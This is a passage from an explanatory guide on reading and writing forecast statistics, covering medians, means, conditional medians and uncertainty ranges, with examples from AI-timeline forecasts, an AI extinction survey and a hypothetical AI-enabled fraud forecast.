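| Raw model output or adjusted judgement? | Judgement | Judgement |

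The table lists the event first because no formula can convert a date for automated coding into a date for superintelligence. Mismatches in the other rows can sometimes be fixed if the publisher gives enough other numbers. Looking further down the same source is often quicker than converting, since many forecasters publish several statistics and journalists report one.

Readers can easily miss that two forecasts by the same person are for different events. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028, while his median for AGI in January 2026 was December 2030. The two-year gap doesn't show that he moved his forecast earlier, because the full automation of AI research should come before AGI, so he could have held both views on the same day. His median for the Automated Coder is a fairer comparison,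 and it moved earlier by only about a year and a half in early 2026.

### How the newspapers measured AI 2027's delay

AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of December 2025, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says AI 2027 gave 2027 as the year of fully autonomous coding, while the new forecast is the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports similar dates and calls the change "about a three-year delay", which doesn't match its own figures for superintelligence, which move from late 2027 to 2034.

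Both articles correctly describe 2027 as the most likely year, which is a mode, but neither explains that the new dates are a different statistic. AI Futures Project objects that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared its old mode with a run of the new model at median parameters. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

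The articles implied that the model run represented Kokotajlo's view, but it used Lifland's parameters, which were the website's default at the time. The comparison was therefore between Kokotajlo's personal judgement of the mode and the raw output of a plug-in run with Lifland's parameters.

Here are the changes in AGI dates with and without the first of those mismatches. A year without a month counts as the middle of that year, following the project's convention.

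| Comparison | Before | After | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old mode and new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's medians | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |

The delay was real, but measuring it from Kokotajlo's mode exaggerates it by a year. The gap of more than six years for superintelligence is much more misleading, because it compares the date in a story built on Kokotajlo's forecast with the result of a model run that used Lifland's numbers. Lifland's median for AGI was already 2031 when the story came out, and he would have expected superintelligence later still. At least half of the gap therefore came from a disagreement between the two men that existed before either changed his mind.

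The newspapers' dates for coding are easier to defend. AI Futures Project says its new model puts full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous one, largely because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model. A move from 2027 to the early 2030s fairly describes that change. But Lifland's own estimate moved less. The old model's two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might have left something out. By the end of 2025, his median for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was mid-2032, about two years later.

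Both articles also quote Kokotajlo's explanation that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". That explanation gives readers reason to doubt a six-year delay.

Another way to measure the delay is to compare the scenario with events so far, which avoids choosing between a mode and a median. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that reality is moving about 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen between three and ten months late. This delay is measured against the scenario, and a forecaster's median can move by more or less than that.

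### What 5% means in a survey

IT Brew's *Researchers guess likelihood of your AI nightmares coming true* reports that experts gave "an average estimate of 5%" for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The figure is a median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. People sometimes use "average" for any central number, but many readers will take it to be the mean, which was 16.2% on one version of the question. Calculating expected deaths from the 5% would give less than a third of the figure that the mean implies.

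Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the median correctly, saying that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. It also notes that the first headlines about the survey were variations on "researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity". Without "half" or "median", that sounds as if the researchers agree on 5%, although their answers ranged widely.

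Saying that half of respondents put the chance of extinction at 5% or more slightly understates the share. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the people who quit the survey or skipped a question were those least worried about extinction. For one set of questions, the true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile. That answer was 5%, the same as the reported median, so at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more. At least half also gave 5% or less, and the two groups overlap because many people chose exactly 5%. A headline writer could make the same answers sound alarming or reassuring by choosing which group to mention.

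A worse mistake is to read the 5% as the share of researchers who are worried. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If one researcher in 20 were certain of extinction and the rest gave it no chance, the median would be zero and the mean 5%. If every researcher gave it a 5% chance, the median and the mean would both be 5%, although no researcher would be certain of extinction.

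The versions of the question also have different time limits. One asks about extinction within a hundred years, and AI Impacts reasons that a 5% median for that version implies a median of at least 5% with no time limit. This is sound, because nobody can consistently give a lower probability for a longer period, and raising some answers can't lower the median. The reverse doesn't hold, so a reader can't use a 5% risk with no time limit as an estimate for this century.

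### The 2047 date is not the middle researcher's

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, says that AI Impacts' survey "puts the median at 2047". The word "median" is defensible because the respondents' averaged probability reaches 50% in 2047, which makes that year the median of the combined forecast. But the report also uses the phrase "median estimates", which suggests that half the researchers gave an earlier date and half a later one.

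The middle date was 2043 among people who answered in years and 2063 among those who answered in probabilities. For machines that can do every occupation, Sarma and colleagues give 2116 as the median, but the middle date among people who answered in years was 2093.

The label matters little when Sarma and colleagues compare one AI Impacts survey with the next, because AI Impacts averaged probabilities in both. They report that the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation 48 years earlier. The label causes problems when someone compares AI Impacts' 2047 with a median across people, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050. An analyst with the individual answers can fix this by combining both sets of forecasts in the same way.

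The age of a forecast also matters. Sarma and colleagues contrast the survey's 2047 with prediction markets and computing-power models that "now" point to the 2030s. They describe the survey as the most recent large one as of early 2026, but researchers answered it in 2023. Part of the gap could be because traders in the markets had seen two more years of AI progress. The date in AI Impacts' next survey, from December 2024, was 2042.

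### Medians that assume the event will happen

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Its median year of 2050 assumes that AGI does arrive before 2100. This is a conditional median, which leaves out every future in which the condition fails. To find the overall chance of AGI by 2050, multiply the two:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

So 2050 is roughly the panel's 40% date. Its overall 50% date is later, when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. Finding that year requires another percentile of the conditional forecast. For example, if the conditional chance rose steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2070, it would reach 62.5% in 2060. The panel's 50% date would then be 13 years later than AI Impacts' 2047, instead of the three years suggested by comparing 2047 with 2050.

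A conditional median can also stay the same when forecasters become more sceptical. Suppose the panel cut its probability of AGI by 2100 from 80% to 60%, but still gave 2050 as the median year if AGI arrives by then. The chance of AGI by 2050 would fall from 40% to 30%. If the probability of AGI by 2100 fell below 50%, there would be no overall median before 2100.

The 40% is only approximate because it multiplies two medians that may come from different people. Here are three invented experts whose median answers match the panel's.

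| Chance of AGI | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Second expert | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third expert | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median expert's overall chance is only 20%. The second expert is fairly sure AGI will come but expects it late, while the third doubts it will come this century. If the experts ranked in the same order in both columns, with the most confident about 2100 also the most confident about 2050, multiplying the medians would give exactly the right answer. Such an ordering seems plausible for real forecasters, but it is better not to rely on it when the individual answers are available. The organisers can multiply each expert's answers first and then take the median.

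Adjusting for other conditions takes more information. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The project presents this as a clarification, so its earlier forecasts probably assumed the same condition and can reasonably be compared with the August ones. But a survey respondent who allows for regulation or a war is answering a different question.

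To convert one of these forecasts, a reader needs the chance that the condition holds and a second forecast for when it doesn't. Kokotajlo's August median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028. Suppose a reader accepts that date if AI development goes at full speed, but thinks there is only a 60% chance of full speed and a 20% chance of reaching the milestone by then otherwise. The overall chance is

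0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%.

The panel's conditional median needs no second forecast. If AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is zero.

### From a median and a range to a mean

Sometimes one model's headline is a mean and another's is a median, even though the event and the conditions match. If the second model also has a 90% equal-tailed interval, and its forecast is close to lognormal, a reader can estimate its mean. Write m for the median, a for the 5th percentile and b for the 95th. Then

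s = ln(b/a) / 3.29 and mean = m × e^(s²/2).

The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve are 3.29 standard deviations apart. The distance is 2.56 for a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile and 3.92 for a 95% range.

In the fraud forecast, the median is $10 million and the range is $1.9 million to $51.8 million. The formula gives s = 1 and a mean of $16.5 million. Suppose a rival model reports an expected loss of $15 million. That estimate is slightly more optimistic than the fraud forecast's mean, though it would look more pessimistic if compared with the median.

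A reader should first check whether the lognormal fits. The median of a lognormal is halfway between the two limits on a logarithmic scale, so it should equal √(a × b). For the fraud forecast this is √(1.9 × 51.8), or 9.9, which is close enough to 10.

The conversion also works in the other direction. The scenario with the poisoned ranking algorithm has a 10th percentile of $30,743 and a 90th percentile of $87,879. If its losses are lognormal, the median is about $52,000 and the mean should be about $56,500. The published mean is $55,884, only 1% lower, so a reader could reasonably compare the estimated median of $52,000 with a median from another model.

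However, a mean and a 95th percentile are not enough to recover the median. If a report gives only an expected loss of $16.5 million and a 95th percentile of $51.8 million, two lognormals match both figures, one with s = 1 and a median of $10 million and the other with s = 2.29 and a median of $1.2 million. A reader needs a third number, such as the 5th percentile, to tell them apart.

### When not to convert

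If the median is far from √(a × b), the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose another fraud forecast has a median of $10 million and a 90% range of $4 million to $100 million. Here √(4 × 100) is 20, twice the median. The formula gives a mean of $16.1 million, almost the same as in the running example. But a lognormal with a different spread on each side of the median matches all three published numbers and has a mean of about $28 million. The formula fails because it averages the narrow spread of the lower half with the wide spread of the upper half, and the upper half affects the mean much more.

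Mistaking one type of range for another is just as serious an error. In the fraud forecast with s = 2, the 80% range runs from $0.77 million to $130 million. A reader who took it for a 90% range would calculate a mean of $34 million, less than half the true $73.9 million. Highest-density intervals don't work in the formula either, because their limits are not the 5th and 95th percentiles.

A good fit in the middle of the distribution also doesn't show that the tail fits. Every forecast in the tail-swap table has the same median and 90% range, so the formula gives $16.5 million for each, but their true means range from $16.1 million to infinity. The conversion is safest when s is well below 1 and there is a real limit on how bad the outcome can be.

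Some published ranges don't describe possible outcomes. If you put the shaded band on Adamczewski's chart or the confidence intervals on AI Impacts' curves into the formula, the result isn't the mean of any forecast. A lognormal also doesn't fit a project that usually achieves nothing, because a lognormal outcome is never zero. An arrival date with some chance of "never" has no finite mean.

In these cases the reader can ask the modeller for the mean, which takes seconds to calculate from the simulated results. If that isn't possible, the two models may still share another statistic. If both give a 95th percentile for the same event under the same conditions, for example, the reader can compare those figures without assuming anything about the shape of either forecast.

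## Writing the headline and the lines beneath it

Readers would rarely need these conversions if modellers printed a few more numbers. No single headline suits everyone, so a modeller can choose a different one for each reader and put the same supporting figures beneath it.

### Five things to state

Whichever number comes first, the summary should give

- the name of the statistic, with "mean" beside "expected loss", since many people take "expected" to mean "likely"
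- the range and the percentiles at its two ends
- any condition, such as firms keeping their current controls or governments not slowing AI development
- the share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of outcomes, and the mean under another plausible tail if the difference matters
- any judgement the modeller added to the model's output, with the unadjusted figure.

A forecast of an arrival date usually has no usable mean, so its fourth line should give the chance that the event never happens.

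A line on the quality of the evidence is also worth including. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that a written note about confidence beside a probability distribution can affect people's decisions. But more detail doesn't always help. In a study described in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026), people's reported trust in COVID-19 forecast maps rose at first as the maps included more forecasts, then levelled off and even fell as the maps became more complex.

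### One forecast for three readers

In the fraud forecast with a median of $10 million and s = 1, the modeller might assume that firms keep their current payment controls, and might raise all the model's losses by a quarter because victims don't report every fraud. An insurer that covers 100 such firms needs to see the mean first.

> Expected fraud loss per insured firm next year: $16.5 million (mean).
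>
> For 100 firms with independent losses, the expected total is $1.65 billion, and the 5th to 95th percentiles are $1.3 billion to $2.0 billion. For a single firm, the median is $10 million and the 5th to 95th percentiles are $1.9 million to $51.8 million. The worst 5% of outcomes account for 26% of the mean, and a heavier tail (Pareto exponent 1.5) would raise the mean to $20 million. We assume that firms keep their current payment controls. We raised the model's results by a quarter to allow for unreported fraud; before that, its mean was $13.2 million.

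The range for the total depends on the losses being independent. If one new fraud tool drove them all up and down together, the range would be $0.19 billion to $5.2 billion. If each policy pays at most $100 million, the mean payout is between $15.7 million and $16.5 million with every tail in the tail-swap table, including the one with an infinite mean. The insurer could then print the capped mean as its headline without worrying about the tail.

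A manager who wants to know what an ordinary year looks like should see the median first.

> In a typical year, we would lose about $10 million to AI-enabled fraud. A worse year is as likely as a better one (median).
>
> Half of all years should fall between $5.1 million and $19.6 million (25th to 75th percentiles), and one year in 20 should cost more than $51.8 million (95th percentile). The headline is unsuitable as an annual budget because the average over many years is $16.5 million (mean), and the worst 5% of years account for 26% of it. We assume we keep our current payment controls. We raised the model's results by a quarter, from a median of $8 million, to allow for unreported fraud.

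"One year in 20" is right only if the spread comes from luck that changes from year to year. If the spread comes from not knowing how good the criminals' tools are, bad years will tend to follow one another, and the modeller should write "a 5% chance next year" instead.

If the finance director is setting a reserve, and each dollar of shortfall costs the firm 19 times as much as a dollar left idle, the right headline is the 95th percentile.

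> A reserve of $52 million would have a 95% chance of covering next year's fraud losses (95th percentile).
>
> If losses exceed the reserve, the shortfall would average $34 million, or $104 million with a heavier tail (Pareto exponent 1.5). The median loss is $10 million, and the 5th percentile is $1.9 million. The mean is $16.5 million, and the worst 5% of outcomes account for 26% of it. We assume our current payment controls stay in place. The model's 95th percentile was $41.4 million before we raised its results by 25% to allow for unreported fraud.

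The heavier tail changes how much the firm would have to borrow in a very bad year, which the director needs to know before relying on a 5% risk. The reserve stays the same because every tail in the table starts at the 95th percentile.

All three summaries include the median, the mean and the 95th percentile, so a manager who hears that finance is reserving $52 million can see that the two departments are using the same forecast.

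### How people fill in a range

Readers given only a range have to guess which values inside it are more likely. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of what people assume. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants saw ranges for various quantities and chose whether all the values were equally likely, the central ones were more likely or the extremes were more likely. Without further clues, people split fairly evenly between "equally likely" and the central values, and a few chose the extremes. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made people less likely to choose either "equally likely" or the extremes.

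The error would be large for the fraud forecast. Readers who assume that every loss between $1.9 million and $51.8 million is equally likely, or who imagine a bell curve centred on that range, will think there is a 50% chance of losing more than $26.9 million. The real chance is 16%. Printing the $10 million median should help, because it shows that half the probability lies near the bottom of the range. But in these studies, seeing a best estimate led people to imagine a roughly normal curve, so the studies are weak evidence that readers can work out a skewed one.

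Wider ranges may also be harder to interpret. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 students the average annual rainfall of invented towns, with a range covering 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% of years. All the ranges implied nearly the same bell curve. The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 or 9 inches of the average. The widest ranges more often led them to imagine a flat distribution or a bell curve that was too spread out. For example, a student who saw that 95% of years were within 12 inches of the average, and treated all those values as equally likely, would put the chance of being within 6 inches at 47.5%, when the right answer was about 68%.

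Being good with numbers did not reliably prevent errors. The more numerate students gave more accurate answers overall but were more likely to imagine a flat distribution. In the studies by Dieckmann and colleagues, by contrast, more numerate people were more likely to see a bell curve.

These results favour a narrower range, though the fan-chart experiment by McMahon and colleagues gave some support for a 90% range. A modeller can print the middle half and the 90% range together, which also shows skew. In the fraud forecast, the middle half runs from $5.1 million to $19.6 million and the 90% range from $1.9 million to $51.8 million, so the wider range extends much further above the middle half than below it.

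*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) also found in two studies that people interpret a vague range to suit what they already believe. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Someone who thinks AI fraud is mostly hype could look at the 90% range and settle on $2 million, but that is harder with a median of $10 million printed above it.

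### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Forecasters may worry that people will trust them less if they print a wide range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave a figure of 1,484,000. Some people also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average ratings across the three topics.

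| Version of the text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, they found that the sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by only 0.15. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

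On the BBC site, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, but trust in the number and in the statisticians didn't change significantly.

Adding "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a number as significantly more uncertain. Such words are common in AI timelines. In late 2025, AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On this evidence, "around" would have little effect, and "lots of uncertainty" might make people trust him somewhat less. If he gave two percentiles instead, he would tell people more and probably lose less of their trust.

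These experiments used facts about the present, and people may react differently to forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) therefore tested both in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't change trust in the source. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, used current or projected deaths, and adding a range had minimal effect for the projections too.

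Other studies have found that showing uncertainty can reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing future COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports two 2025 trials of ways to present the evidence on whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19. In Norway, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy. The drop in the US was smaller and not statistically significant. Telling people about the uncertainty also made them less likely to say they would wear glasses.

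The ranges in most of these studies were much narrower than those in AI forecasts. The top of the COVID-19 range is 3.4 times the bottom, compared with 27 times for the fraud forecast. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* suggests that people respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. But in the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people who saw a range twice as wide did not find the number significantly more uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A modeller could print last year's range, or the range for a more familiar risk, for comparison.

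### Dots that readers can count

A quantile dot plot replaces a smooth probability curve with a few dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. For the fraud forecast, one dot lies above $50 million, so the finance director can see that the chance of breaching the loan terms is about 1 in 20.

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) asked 408 people to decide when to go to a bus stop, up to 40 times each, using one of ten displays. Participants earned coins, worth real money, for time spent on something enjoyable and for reaching their destination early, and lost coins while waiting at the stop. After each decision, the computer drew an arrival time at random and showed the participant the result.

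By the last round, people who saw a 50-dot plot made choices worth an average of 97% of the best possible payoff. That was 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8), and the dot-plot group's choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each minute worked nearly as well. Results for written percentiles depended on which one people read. Those told that the bus had an 85% chance of arriving at or after a given time did little better than people with no uncertainty information, while those given the 60% or 99% equivalent did almost as well as people with dots. A modeller who prints one percentile in words therefore needs to choose it carefully.

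Studies of other tasks provide supporting evidence. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several evaluations in which people drew better statistical conclusions from dot plots than from intervals. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain an AI's predictions were.

Bus passengers also had dozens of chances to learn from their mistakes, which someone reading a forecast of automated AI research doesn't get. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) notes that people who read a probability display correctly don't always make the best decision. Dot plots also need a key. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants were unfamiliar with dot plots and found them fuzzier than a smooth curve, but a second group that got an explanation first found them more concrete.

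A dot plot is a poor way to show an unstable mean. Giving the fraud forecast a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.1 more than doubles its mean, but on a 20-dot plot only the top dot moves, from $71 million to $97 million. The insurer would still need the tail figures in writing.

### Leaving out the headline

Some people would rather have no headline number. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that readers often ignore confidence information and remember only the key number. It suggests plotting a cloud of individual outcomes and leaving out the mean, so readers have to think about the spread. For AI timelines, Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates. A single headline year could hide that disagreement.

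But readers will then choose a number themselves, as Taylor warned about central banks' scenarios. If they see only "$1.9 million to $51.8 million", the obvious choice is the midpoint, $26.9 million. That is the 84th percentile of the forecast, far above both the median and the mean, and no decision rule leads to it.

There is also little evidence that a headline number does harm when the range is beside it. In a pilot of the bus experiment, people performed about equally well whether or not their display included the most likely arrival time. Leaving out the central number may even reduce trust. In the third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, about 1,200 people read that unemployment had fallen. Trust in the figure was about half a point lower among people who read "by between 17,000 and 215,000" than among those who read "by 116,000". When the text gave both the number and the range,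 the drop was 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

None of these experiments tracked which number readers later used, so they don't settle the question. It still seems better for the modeller to choose the number than to leave the choice to the reader.

### Revising a forecast

A revised forecast should use the same headline statistic as the original and update every line beneath it. Suppose new data leave the fraud forecast's median at $10 million but raise s from 1 to 1.2. The manager's headline doesn't change, but the insurer's rises from $16.5 million to $20.5 million and the finance director's from $52 million to $72 million. A manager who read only "no change" would miss the large increase in risk.

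Sometimes a modeller has a good reason to switch the headline statistic, such as a new reader who needs to set a budget. Suppose last year's headline was the median, this year's will be the mean, and losses have fallen slightly.

| Fraud forecast | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $10 million | $9 million |
| Mean | $16.5 million | $14.8 million |

Someone who compared the two headlines would think the forecast had risen by almost half, from $10 million to $14.8 million, when it had fallen by a tenth. The modeller can prevent this by printing both statistics for both years.

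> Expected fraud loss next year: $14.8 million (mean), down from $16.5 million.
>
> Last year our headline was the median, which has fallen from $10 million to $9 million. We now lead with the mean because the finance team uses this figure for its budget.

This is easy if the modeller has saved last year's simulated results. A modeller who has only last year's median should compare it with this year's and present the mean as a new figure with no earlier value.

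Readers also need to know why a number changed. New evidence, a corrected error and a different model can all move it, but readers learn about the world only from the new evidence. If the model has changed, the modeller can run the new version on last year's inputs to separate the two effects. Suppose the old model gave a mean of $16.5 million last year, and the new model gives $15.5 million with the same inputs and $14.8 million with this year's. About $1 million of the fall comes from the change of model, and $0.7 million from new evidence.

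AI Futures Project's record of its forecasts does much of this well. It lists the forecasters' own views and the raw results of each model in separate rows, and it dates and explains many of the changes. In July 2025, for example, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

The record is less consistent about which event is being forecast. It plots two of Kokotajlo's forecasts as medians for AGI: his November 2020 statement that there was about a 50% chance of reaching "the point of no return" by 2030, and his 2023 median for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Someone could easily give different dates for those two events and for AGI. Because the record quotes the original statements, readers can at least spot the difference and leave those points out.
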